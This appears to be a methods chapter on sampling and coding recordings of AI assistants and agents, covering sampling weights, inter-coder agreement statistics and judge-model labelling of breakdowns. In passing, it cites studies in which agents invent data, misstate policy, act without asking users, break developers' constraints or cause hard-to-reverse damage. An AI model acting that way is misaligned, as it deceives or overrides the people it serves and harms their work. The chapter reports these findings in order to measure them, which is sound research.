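Many teams read only failed runs. Annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, started with 1,674 failed runs and kept 1,243. They discarded runs they could not judge fairly, for example because the agent's answer was acceptable after all or the recording was incomplete. Written discard rules like these are worth copying because they keep coders from blaming an agent for a faulty answer key, but the sample still included no successful runs.

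A researcher who codes only failed episodes cannot tell whether a behaviour is related to failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, and the agents usually did nothing about it. Agents in successful runs may ignore just as much contrary evidence and succeed by luck, so the failed runs alone don't show that ignoring it is an important cause of failure.

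Reading only failed episodes causes a more serious problem for studies of assistance, because it misses poor assistance in episodes that succeed. The assistant that broke ten of the player's blocks and put them back, for example, still finished the house. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found similar cases among real agents when they re-examined runs on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. Depending on the model and the type of customer, 27% to 78% of the successes involved a violation, such as misstating a policy, inventing data or disregarding what the customer wanted.

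Some violations hardly affect the person. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also reports rule-breaking in runs with a perfect score, but its main example is an agent that wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. This happened in 128 of 140 runs with Claude models. It broke the system's protocol, though a customer would probably not have noticed. Coders therefore need to apply the assistance codes to successful runs themselves instead of relying on a count of broken rules.

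Evidence from the people being helped is more relevant. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Students expressed regret when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the output as successful. They trusted the agent least with emailing a professor (3.10 out of 5), and that was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65).

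Leaving out successes can also distort a comparison between assistants. In *AgentLens* (2026), 10.7% of successful coding runs reached a correct result through a weak process, but the share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. A team that read only failures would miss far more of these runs from some models than from others.

### When people do not complain

Selecting only episodes where users complained misses failures that users didn't mention, though complaints are easy to search for and show that the problem bothered someone. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was plainly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

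The 79% overstates how often people keep quiet when they have a chance to object, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and never responded to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is still large and is the more useful figure for assistance. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the one-message requests and again found mostly invisible failures, but no user saw those answers, so nobody could have complained.

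Tang and colleagues point out that developers' silence hides some kinds of failure more than others. Developers tend to object in the chat when an assistant breaks an explicit rule or does too much, but they can fix a small coding error in the editor without commenting. In the study's data, 38% of breakdowns involved a violated constraint and 18% involved faulty code. If developers objected to 60% of violations and 25% of coding errors (invented figures), then for every 100 breakdowns in the data there would really have been about 63 violations and 72 coding errors, making coding errors the more common failure.

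Some users are also more likely than others to stay silent. In *Feedback by Design*, inexperienced users were especially likely to abandon a chatbot, and some had not known they could give it feedback. The hands-off users Guo and colleagues identified rarely intervened, so a search for interventions would mostly return episodes from other people. A search for complaints may also miss some of the worst cases, because Mittal and colleagues found that users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

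Richer recordings, such as video, can reveal errors that users don't complain about. In Stiber and colleagues' study of a coffee robot, coders watching video saw people react in some way to nearly every error, but people spoke to the robot after only 14% of errors. A search of what they said to it would have missed most of the reactions. In text logs, a repeated request can be a sign that the user worked around a failure without complaining. Ren and Ahn found that after a session ended in failure, the user's next session repeated the request in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a success. Each of these signs misses some failures, so a team that samples by complaint should also code a random sample of episodes without complaints.

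### Estimating a rate from a mixed sample

Suppose a team has 2,000 episodes, and a log measure flags 200 of them as possible obstructions. Coders read 100 flagged episodes, chosen at random, and find an obstruction in 40. They also read 100 random unflagged episodes and find one in 2. Pooling the results gives 42 out of 200, or 21%. This is far too high, because flagged episodes make up half the sample but only a tenth of the collection. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

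$$\frac{200 \times 0.40 + 1{,}800 \times 0.02}{2{,}000} = \frac{80 + 36}{2{,}000} = 5.8\%$$

Equivalently, each coded episode counts for $N_h/n_h$ episodes, where $N_h$ is the number of episodes in its group and $n_h$ is the number that coders read. Here a flagged episode counts for 2 and an unflagged one for 18. Ren and Ahn used this weighting to correct for oversampling difficult sessions.

These weights also show where the uncertainty comes from. One more obstruction among the flagged episodes would raise the estimate from 5.8% to 5.9%, but one more among the unflagged episodes would raise it to 6.7%. The squared standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is approximately:

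$$0.1^2 \times \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + 0.9^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{100} = 0.000024 + 0.000159$$

The unflagged group contributes 87% of the total. With only two cases, the true rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.0% (an exact 95% interval). Even if the flagged group's 40% were exactly right, that range would put the overall rate between 4.2% and 10.3%. If the unflagged group's 2% were exactly right instead, the uncertainty about the flagged group would put the overall rate between 4.8% and 6.8%.

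A team that only wants to estimate the rate should therefore read more unflagged episodes. The best split of 200 readings would be about 56 flagged and 144 unflagged, which lowers the standard error from 1.35 to 1.24 percentage points. But coders would expect to find about 25 obstructions with this split instead of 42, and a team still refining its codes may prefer the split that gives it more examples. A simple random sample of 200 would be worse on both measures, with about 12 obstructions and a standard error of 1.65 points.

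Reading only the flagged episodes would find the estimated 80 obstructions among them and miss the other 36. The calculation also assumes the coders' labels are correct. If a judge model does the coding, its errors need a separate correction.

### What finding nothing means

If the coders had found no obstruction in the 100 unflagged episodes, the team could not have concluded that there were none. When the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random episodes contain no case is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the *rule of three*:

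$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If coders find no obstructions in 100 random episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That would mean 54 obstructions among 1,800 unflagged episodes, compared with an estimated 80 in the flagged group. Coders would have to read 300 episodes and find none to lower the upper limit to 1%.

A random sample this small will probably miss rare but serious failures. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers labelled a random 100 breakdowns by hand, and that sample had only about a 7% chance of including any of the 11 whose damage was hard to reverse. Their agreement therefore probably doesn't show whether they would agree on the most serious cases. To check a code for rare failures, a team has to search for candidates and read them all.

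### Checking what the selection missed

Researchers can test any filter by reading some of what it rejected. Wang and colleagues did this for their taxonomy of 695 incidents. They had searched the two incident collections by product name, tag and title words, which excluded 2,775 records. They screened a random 280 of these and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted an existing code.

At the same rate, the search found about three quarters of the relevant incidents in the collections and missed about 228. This could bias counts, since the missed incidents may differ from the ones with a well-known product name or "agent" in the title. The result for the codes is more reassuring, because 23 incidents included no new kind of failure. By the rule of three, though, a new kind could still occur in up to 13% of the missed incidents, or around 30 of them.

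When testing an automatic classifier, how the cases are chosen matters more than how many there are. Mittal and colleagues tested theirs on 95 posts, of which they chose 70 because the classifier had found a failure in them and drew only 25 at random. The classifier found failures in fewer than 3% of all posts, so 25 random posts would be expected to contain at most one. The test therefore provides little evidence about failures the classifier missed.

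Teams should also check whose sessions are in the sample. Ren and Ahn first drew 120 sessions, then found that 13 came from one internal test account. They removed test traffic from the whole collection, which left 107 sessions in the sample.

### Several episodes from one person

Episodes from the same person resemble one another, so 100 episodes from five people carry less information than 100 from different people. For groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

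$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, $m$ the number per person, and ρ the correlation between episodes from the same person. If ρ were 0.2, a moderate value chosen for illustration, Guo and colleagues' 400 episodes, 20 from each person, would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones. If a search of them found no cases, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3.6% on the rate, compared with 0.75% for 400 independent episodes.

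Treating turns from the same user as independent produces false findings. Ren and Ahn randomly split their users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference a test found was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn as independent produced at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, compared with about 28% expected from seven independent tests. A test that treated the user as the unit, with thresholds tuned on half of the splits, did so in 4.5%.

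Breakdowns can cluster by project as well as by person. Tang and colleagues found a breakdown in 52% of sessions when the previous session in the same code repository had one, and in 34% when it did not. A team should therefore sample people or projects first, then a limited number of episodes from each. It should also say whether a rate refers to episodes or to people. In Ren and Ahn's data, the same failures affected 3.6% of turns, 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users.

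### Long recordings

Long episodes are slow to code. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked every action and claim in 20 runs by research agents, about 8,800 items in total. One pass through the 20 runs took 25 to 50 hours of work.

Leaving out long episodes is the easiest way to save coding time, but a team that does so will underestimate the rate of technical failures, because longer episodes are more likely to have them. In Ren and Ahn's data, 3.4% of one-turn sessions had a technical failure, compared with 16.7% of sessions with five or more turns.

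Cutting out the middle of long texts can be just as misleading. Ren and Ahn at first gave their judge model only the beginning and end of long answers, which for the agent's longest reports was about 6% of the text. About 90% of the shortened reports seemed free of contradictions, but when the model was given 20 full reports, only one seemed free of them. Tang and colleagues also shortened long assistant turns but kept everything developers wrote, which preserves the developers' objections but may lose the actions that caused them.

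Reading only the last part of a run, where the failure becomes visible, has the same drawback. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, half had made the decisive error by step 7, but half showed no sign of it until around step 16. If coders can't read every long episode in full, it is better to treat long episodes as a separate group, read a random sample of them from start to finish, and weight the results.

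### How many episodes need two coders?

Researchers differ widely in how much of their material they have two people code. The share is smallest in large collections where a judge model codes most of the episodes. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, three experts coded 50 of 800 runs in which agents carried out scientific research, and a judge model coded the rest.

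| Source | Material | Coded by at least two people | Who labelled the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed runs | All | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | 139 (20%) | One of two authors |
| Fei and colleagues | 800 runs | 50 (6%) | Judge model |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 breakdowns | 100 (0.6%) | Judge model |
| Mittal and colleagues | 163,487 posts | 95 (0.06%) | Judge model |

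Zhao and colleagues were able to double-code every episode because a language model drafted the labels and the annotators then checked them. Two people who start from the same draft may agree partly because of the draft, so this double-coding is weaker evidence of reliability than independent coding would be.

Whether a team has double-coded enough depends on how many examples of each code both coders saw, so the percentage of episodes is a poor guide. Wang and colleagues double-coded a generous 20%, but only 38 of their 695 incidents involved limited visibility, so a random fifth would contain about eight of those. In the worked example, a random 40 of the 200 coded episodes would include about eight obstructions, almost all of them flagged. It is better to choose the episodes by label, with perhaps 20 that the first coder marked as obstruction and 20 that the first coder did not. The second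 coder should not know which are which, and the team must reweight the results before reporting agreement for the whole collection.

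## How are coders trained, and how is their agreement measured?

Two people can apply the same codebook to the same episode and still choose different codes. Training reduces the disagreements that come from reading the rules differently, and agreement statistics measure how much disagreement remains. These statistics mean little if coders have learned the answers instead of the rules, and much of the training procedure is meant to prevent that.

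### From practice to independent coding

Coders first practise on episodes from outside the study set, because they will discuss these episodes and could not label them independently afterwards. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding language, recommends about 15 minutes of introduction. The new coder learns what the categories mean and where to record decisions, then tries the scheme on a very small data set. The trainer should not reveal which patterns the researchers expect, or explain anything that the written scheme leaves out. If a coder of the building game asks whether a block placed in a doorway counts as obstruction, the researchers should put the answer in the codebook.

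The coders then label a batch of practice episodes independently and put the results in a table, with one coder's codes as rows and the other's as columns. Counts off the diagonal are disagreements, which often cluster in a few cells. If one coder chose "agent takeover" in ten places where the other chose "obstruction", the boundary between those codes is unclear. If one coder used "cannot determine" three times as often as the other, they probably differ in how much evidence they require.

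Discussing coders' disagreements can reveal a missing category. In *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026), two people coded what students wrote about their courses. They sometimes disagreed about whether a passage described a personal experience or a connection with others. Many of these passages were about what "we" did as a group, which fitted neither code, so the team added a code for group experience. For codes that depended on interpretation, new keywords and contrasts with neighbouring codes were not enough, and the team had to add whole example passages and explain why each code applied. Codebooks for assistive agents will probably need such examples more for misread goals than for obstruction.

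After each codebook revision, coders need new episodes to label. *Achieving Reliability* warns that coders who keep recoding the same material gradually memorise the "correct" labels, so their agreement can rise even if the rules are no clearer. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a study of a chatbot that guided people through reflection on their careers. Two coders labelled 40 turns, compared their labels and revised the codebook. They then independently coded 200 new turns, half by the chatbot and half by participants.

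Researchers should decide in advance how much agreement they require before the real coding starts. There is no standard threshold. For agreement corrected for chance, *Achieving Reliability* aims for 0.80 and accepts 0.75 for particularly difficult schemes. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, cites a rule that 95% of the codes should reach 0.8. That rule could exempt the codes a study is about, so it is safer to list the codes that must reach the threshold.

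The final test needs new material and a coder who did not help write the rules. According to the textbook chapter, researchers should publish the agreement from this test instead of that from earlier rounds.

Coders can also change their habits over weeks of work, which is called *drift*. Someone who has watched fifty serious obstructions may stop marking minor ones. To check for this, a team can slip a few already coded episodes into each batch and compare the new labels with the old ones. Comparing the two coders' labels can miss drift, because coders who talk to each other may drift in the same direction. Every batch should also contain episodes from all the assistants, or drift could look like a difference between the assistants.

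### Two studies of failing agents

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected failures of AI agents from research papers and GitHub. They coded each failure for its source (the agent, something outside it, or both), its type, the stage of work and the capability involved. In a pilot, agreement between coders (κ) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases, so the team refined the rules for these cases. Under the final rules, choosing a bad tool in a plan belongs to the planning stage, but giving the right tool malformed input belongs to execution.

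After Li and colleagues had frozen the rules, a second person practised on a separate set, then coded 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from papers without seeing the earlier labels. κ ranged from 0.61 for the stage of failures from papers to 0.79 for their source. The team had changed the rules as well as preparing a new coder, so this was not a controlled test of training. But these figures are good evidence that someone other than the main coder could apply the finished codebook.

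In Fei and colleagues' study, three experts independently labelled 50 runs by research agents, then added, merged or clarified categories. They did this for five rounds, and their agreement reached a κ of 0.85 in the last.

Repeated rounds on the same 50 runs can show that the experts are able to settle their differences and write rules that cover those runs, but not how well they would agree on new ones. By the fifth round, the experts had fitted the rules to these runs. They had also discussed the runs four times, so they may have agreed partly from memory. Their agreement score of 0.85 is higher than any of Li and colleagues' figures, but it comes from an easier test. A sixth round on 50 new runs would have shown how much of the improvement carried over.

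The 0.85 is also a single figure for all 45 kinds of failure in the final codebook. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each kind separately, and they are less confident in codes that require judging the agent's reasoning than in codes for failures that leave evidence in files. One of the 45 appeared as an established failure in only one of the 800 runs they eventually coded. The sample of 50 very likely contained no clear case of it, so the experts' agreement is almost no evidence of how reliably that code can be applied.

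### Settling disagreements

After measuring agreement, researchers still need a single label for each event. Choosing one when the coders disagree is called *adjudication*. The coders can discuss the case, or a third person can decide. Halpin warns that in a discussion one coder may simply give in, or the more senior or insistent coder may win. A third person who sees both coders' reasons but not their names is less likely to defer to rank.

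*CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that work on software with a graphical interface, gives an unusually full account of this step. Two reviewers coded the same 32 runs and differed on 110 entries. Adjudication changed the main reviewer's label in 17 of them, perhaps because the main reviewer was usually right or because adjudication favoured the existing label. Many disagreements were about whether something was "not observed" or "unknown", and clearer rules might have prevented these. The paper also discloses that the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results.

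Researchers should calculate agreement before adjudicating or discarding anything. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people each marked the decisive error in 110 failed coding runs. In 24 runs, no two of them chose the same step, and the researchers excluded those runs. The published agreement of 0.67 covers only the other 86, so it overstates how well people agree on failed coding runs.

### Who should code, and what should they know?

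Coders should not know which assistant they are watching. Someone who believes that assistant B is the improved version may see the same pause as careful in B and slow in A. Removing the names may not be enough, because assistants can differ recognisably in speed or style. Researchers can test the blinding by asking coders to guess which assistant each episode shows. Coders also should not see the final score, or labels from other coders or a judge model, before they have recorded their own.

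Even careful coders may find one assistant harder to judge than another. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer, and their agreement (κ) was 0.88 for one agent and 0.77 for another. A study that compares assistants should therefore report agreement for each, because noisier labels for one can distort the comparison.

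Each coder should also see every assistant equally often. In *CodeTracer* (2026), each coder labelled the runs of all 15 combinations of model and agent on each of their tasks, so a strict coder was strict with all 15. One drawback is that a run may look worse if the coder has just watched a better one, so it helps to vary the order.

Who should apply a code depends on the expertise it requires. Recognising that a coding assistant has undone somebody's work may take a programmer, but most people can tell from a video whether a robot is standing in someone's way. For judgements that need no special expertise, a team can pay crowd workers and combine several labels for each episode. Crowd workers usually see only a few episodes each, so they get little practice, and combining their labels cannot remove a mistake that most of them share.

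In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied outsiders' ratings of conversations with recommendation systems. Combining the ratings gave moderately reliable scores for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, but much less reliable ones for rapport. Many of the ratings meant to measure separate qualities also reflected one general impression of quality. A coder who judges this way might find obstruction in any episode they disliked, so a code should require evidence of a particular action.

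Annotators can apply very different standards. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether users' messages in conversations with a language model sounded natural. One rated 11.9% of messages natural and another rated all of them natural. The majority label was "natural" for 82.1% of messages, which doesn't show how little the annotators agreed (κ = 0.057).

Outsiders are poor substitutes for the person being helped when a code depends on what that person felt or wanted. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in written posts with the writers' own labels and found κ values from 0 to 0.45. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a related problem in tests of computer-use agents. A language model played the user, had full information about the user's needs, and rated its satisfaction with the results. Two people who rated the same results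 without seeing the original task agreed more with an external judge, which also rated from outside the conversation (κ of 0.52 and 0.60), than with the simulated user. Yet the simulated user's ratings better separated successes from failures. Although the user was simulated, the result shows that raters can agree because they are missing the same information.

The person the assistant helped also has drawbacks as a coder. They know which assistant they worked with, they may want to be polite, and nobody else can check their account of what they wanted. It is reasonable to have this person state the goal and point out where the assistant went against it, and to have trained coders apply the codes.

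### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of decisions on which two coders agree, written $p_o$ below. It is easy to understand, but some agreement would occur even if both coders guessed. The other three measures correct for this with the same formula:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The measures differ in how they estimate $p_e$. For a code that each coder either marks or leaves unmarked, let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of episodes that the two coders mark, and let $m$ be their average.

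| Measure | Chance agreement $p_e$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ | Each coder assigns labels at random, at their own rate |
| Krippendorff's α | $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, with a small correction for sample size | Both coders draw labels at random from one shared pool |
| Gwet's AC1 | $2m(1-m)$ | Coders guess only on some hard cases, and there are few of these when almost all labels are the same |

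Cohen's κ measures agreement between two coders. Krippendorff's α and AC1 can measure it among more than two, and α also works with missing labels and with ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe.

Because κ depends on how often each coder uses each category, it can be higher when one coder is biased relative to the other. *Achieving Reliability* gives an example from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised α. Two pairs of coders sort 100 items into three categories, and each pair agrees on 46. The first pair's disagreements are spread evenly. In the second pair, whenever the coders disagree, the same coder chooses the later category. κ is 0.19 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, although the second is no more reliable. α is 0.19 for both.

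### A rare code, worked through

Suppose two coders check 200 episodes for obstruction, with these results:

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Coder A does not | 4 | 188 |

They agree on 4 + 188 = 192 episodes, or 96%. Each coder marks 8 episodes, so $a$, $b$ and $m$ are all 0.04. For κ, chance agreement is $0.04^2 + 0.96^2 = 0.9232$, which gives:

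$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9232}{1 - 0.9232} = 0.48$$

For AC1, chance agreement is $2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.0768$, which gives:

$$AC1 = \frac{0.96 - 0.0768}{1 - 0.0768} = 0.96$$

A further measure, *agreement on positive cases*, ignores the episodes that neither coder marked. It divides the marks that have a match from the other coder by all the marks:

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{8 + 8} = 0.50$$

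| Measure | Result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 92% to 98% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Agreement on positive cases | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.79 |

The figures differ because of the 188 episodes that neither coder marked. Percent agreement gives full credit for these episodes, and AC1 gives almost full credit. κ and α give little credit, because two coders who each marked 4% of episodes at random would also leave most episodes unmarked. If obstruction were common, the measures would be nearly equal. With 96 episodes marked by both coders, 4 by each coder alone and 96 by neither, percent agreement is still 96%, agreement on positive cases is 0.96, and κ, α and AC1 are all 0.92.

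For a study of obstruction, agreement on positive cases is the most useful single figure. When one of these coders marks an obstruction, the other has marked it only half the time. An AC1 of 0.96 on its own would not show this. The best practice is to publish the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

κ alone can mislead as well. For one of Webb and colleagues' rare codes, two coders agreed on 95.7% of 92 passages, but κ was 0. With so few disagreements, a κ of exactly 0 means that one coder never used the code. After the team revised the codebook and coded new passages, agreement on this code rose to 100%, with no κ. That is what happens when neither coder uses a code at all, so the perfect score is no evidence that they understood it in the same way.

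Some researchers report an adjusted κ for rare codes, which for a yes/no code is $2p_o - 1$. Nepal and colleagues did so for "challenge", a code for chatbot turns that raised a doubt the participant had not. The ordinary κ was 0.34 and the adjusted κ was 0.86. With 100 turns and a rare code, only one set of counts fits both figures. One coder marked nine challenges, and the other marked two of those nine. Agreement on positive cases was therefore only 0.36. The adjusted κ obscures this disagreement, and the study's estimate that the chatbot challenged people in 1.2% of its turns depends partly on which coder had understood the rule correctly.

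Each code needs its own agreement score because common codes can hide poor agreement on rare ones. The rare code in the worked example has a κ of 0.48, but pooling it with the common code that both coders marked 96 times gives a κ of 0.90.

Each agreement figure also needs a confidence interval, because the figure for a rare code depends on only a few episodes. In the worked example, if both coders had marked just one of the eight disputed episodes, κ would have risen from 0.48 to 0.57. If several episodes come from the same person, the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling people, not single episodes.

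### Agreement on timing

Coders may agree that something went wrong but disagree about when. The simplest remedy is a *tolerance window*, which counts two marks as a match if they are within a set distance of each other. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, had computer science students look for the earliest decisive error in long failed runs by AI agents. Two students chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and steps no more than five apart in 50.3%. In 38.1% of comparisons, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Most disagreements were therefore too large to be about where the same error began. The students had probably picked different errors, a problem that a wider window would not fix.

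The same window allows much more chance agreement in a short episode. If two coders picked steps at random in a run of 156 steps, about the average length in this collection, they would land within five steps of each other 7% of the time. In a run of 20 steps, they would do so 48% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose the window before they see the labels and report the agreement expected by chance.

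For video, researchers can instead divide the recording into seconds and compare the coders' labels for each. Suppose that in a 600-second recording, coder A marks an obstruction from second 101 to 110, and coder B marks it from 105 to 114. They agree on 592 of the 600 seconds, or 98.7%, but κ is 0.59, which seems low for two people who marked the same event four seconds apart. The measure also gives long events more weight than short ones. And because adjacent seconds are similar, a confidence interval that treats them as 600 independent decisions will be much too narrow.

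Another approach compares whole stretches. *Intersection over union* divides the time that both coders marked by the time that at least one of them marked, which gives 6/14, or 0.43, in this example. *BenchTrace* (2026), which compares failures marked by two language models, counts two stretches as a match if this value is at least 0.5. By that rule, the stretches marked by coders A and B would not match, and each would count as an event that the other coder missed. A threshold of 0.5 is strict for events that last only a few seconds, because a small difference in reaction time removes much of the overlap.

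Once the stretches are matched, researchers can calculate agreement on positive cases for events. If one coder marks ten events, the other marks eight, and six events match, then 12 of the 18 marks match, and agreement is 0.67. Researchers cannot calculate κ for whether an event occurred, because nobody can count the non-events that both coders left unmarked. They can calculate κ for the codes on the matched events, as *BenchTrace* does for types of failure. But this κ covers only events that both coders noticed, so it can be high even when each missed half of what the other found. A study of assistance should report both figures, along with the typical difference between the coders' start times.

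### Should researchers report agreement at all?

Some qualitative researchers prefer to reach a consensus and report no agreement statistic. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people with no data visualization training as they made charts with ChatGPT. Three coders annotated the 60 sessions in three rounds of 20. After each round, they reviewed every annotation together, resolved their differences and revised the codebook, which ended with 64 codes. They then updated the annotations of earlier sessions to match. Lee and colleagues report no inter-rater reliability because they kept only the consensus labels, and they describe repeated discussion as their main way of keeping the coding reliable.

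A serious argument for working this way is that when researchers are still discovering what is in the recordings, two coders who see different things may both be right, and an agreement statistic would count their difference as an error. Halpin also argues that an agreement figure from coders who developed the codebook together can create an "illusion of rigor", because a reader may take the team's agreement with itself as proof that anyone could repeat the coding.

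Quantitative content analysts reply that a codebook is a measuring instrument. *Achieving Reliability* summarises Kimberly Neuendorf's position as being that the procedure should be explicit enough for any reasonably qualified person to get the same results. Three coders who talk until they agree cannot show this, because three others might have reached a different consensus. The chapter itself accepts that some meanings are clear only to people who were there, but it treats agreement with a second coder as a test of whether researchers have explained their categories well enough for readers to follow.

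Whether researchers need to report κ should depend on how they use the labels. It adds little if they only want to find kinds of failure, but counts and comparisons need more evidence that the coding is consistent. Lee and colleagues also gave the 60 opening prompts to Gemini and Claude, coded the responses and compared the three systems. If the coders became stricter over time, or judged one system more harshly, some of the differences they found could come from the coding, and readers have no agreement figure to help them judge that risk.

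Researchers can discuss their labels and still report a figure for agreement. Lee and colleagues' coders worked independently before each meeting, so the team could have saved their labels from the last round, when the codebook was nearly finished, and calculated agreement from them. Halpin likewise recommends measuring agreement only once no more codes will be added.

### What high agreement does not prove

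Coders can agree on a bad rule. If a codebook for the building game defined agent takeover as the agent placing any block within two cells of the person, coders with access to the log would agree almost perfectly, but they would also count a lot of welcome help as takeover.

Coders can also agree because they share an influence. Zhao and colleagues' two annotators, for instance, reached κ values of 0.78 to 0.94 after starting from the same model-written draft. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their two coders came from the same institution and may have shared assumptions, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

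Even careful coders may misplace the mistake in a failed run, and if two of them choose the same late step, they will agree perfectly but both be wrong about the cause. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares where readers located the mistake in failed runs with how the agent's probability of success changed from step to step. One careful human reader avoided flagging successful runs, which suggests good judgement, but in the failed runs put most labels at points where the probability had already fallen or was not changing. Similarly, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged none of the ten successful runs mixed in as decoys, but in 30 failed runs it put only one label inside the interval that decided the outcome.

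To find errors that coders share, researchers need evidence that did not come from the coders, such as a replay of the episode in a simulation or the goals that participants wrote down before the task.

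## Can a language model apply the codebook?

Coders who spend 20 minutes on a single run cannot read tens of thousands of sessions, so researchers running large studies use a judge model for most of the coding. The model has to find the parts of a trajectory that need a code, then choose the right code for each. Where researchers have compared the results with human coding, judge models were fairly good at labelling what an assistant visibly did, but worse at identifying why it happened, how much damage it caused and whether anyone repaired it.

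### Finding breakdowns in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues describe both jobs in unusual detail. They used 14,789 chats that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat*, both public collections. The sessions cover 1,639 code repositories and run from September 2024 to April 2026. The assistant worked inside a code editor in 12,231 sessions and ran from the command line in the other 8,343. One model, GPT-5.4, extracted, filtered and labelled the breakdowns.

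The team counted a breakdown only where the developer objected in the chat, so there was always a message the model could quote as evidence. For each session, GPT-5.4 read the whole conversation and wrote one record per breakdown. Each record contained a description, a confidence rating and word-for-word quotations with their turn numbers. In the prompt, the team instructed the model to prefer a few well-supported records to a long list, and to return nothing if nothing qualified. After dropping the low-confidence records, the team had 29,896 left.

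The researchers read 100 of these and found two recurring errors. First, the model judged the assistant by its own norms. It might criticise an assistant for editing a file without asking, even though the developer had shown no sign of minding. Second, the model blamed the assistant for things the log could not show. For example, when an assistant wrote that it would update a file, the model might record that it never did. But many platforms display file edits outside the chat, so the edit may well have happened.

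Both errors would distort codes for assistance. A model biased toward assistants that always ask first will code welcome help as agent takeover. If the log omits the assistant's actions, the assistant will seem to ignore corrections that it followed.

The extraction prompt already required visible pushback and direct evidence, so repeating the requirement was unlikely to help. Tang and colleagues instead added a second pass, in which GPT-5.4 received only a record and its quotations and decided whether the quotations supported the claim. It had to give a reason for each rejection, usually one of eight the team had written. The second pass kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%. Missing context accounted for 57.7% of the rejections, and the model's own norms accounted for most of the rest.

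In a test, the team removed the eight written reasons from the prompt and kept only the general question. The share of records that passed rose from 56.2% to 74.0%. The team read 30 of the extra records, and 27 were false.

Two experts checked 200 of the final records to measure *precision*, the share of records that describe a real breakdown. Every quotation appeared in the original session, and 93% of the records described a real breakdown (95% interval 89% to 96%). At that rate, about 1,100 of the 16,118 records would not describe one.

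There is less evidence on *recall*, the share of real breakdowns that the pipeline found. Two annotators rated 30 sessions from 0 (the pipeline missed valid breakdowns) to 2 (it captured all of them), and the average was 1.77. This can't be read as 88% recall, because a rating of 1 means "partially complete", which could describe a list that missed one breakdown or several. A session with no breakdowns also gets a 2 if the model returns an empty list, and probably more than half of all sessions have none.

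Shortening the assistant's long turns may also have affected what the model found. The team reran the extraction with the full text on another 30 sessions. Of all the breakdowns found in either run, 81.8% appeared in both.

### How well the labels matched people's

To test the labelling, two researchers independently labelled 100 breakdowns and then settled their differences, producing a *gold set* of agreed labels that serves as the standard. They added more cases for two of the rows below, which apply to few breakdowns. The figures are proportions of matching labels, with no correction for chance.

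| What the label records | The two people with each other | Judge model with the gold set | Average person with the gold set, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the breakdown | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cause | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Severity of damage | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| What was damaged | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Whether anyone resolved it | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Who resolved it | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
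| Average | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

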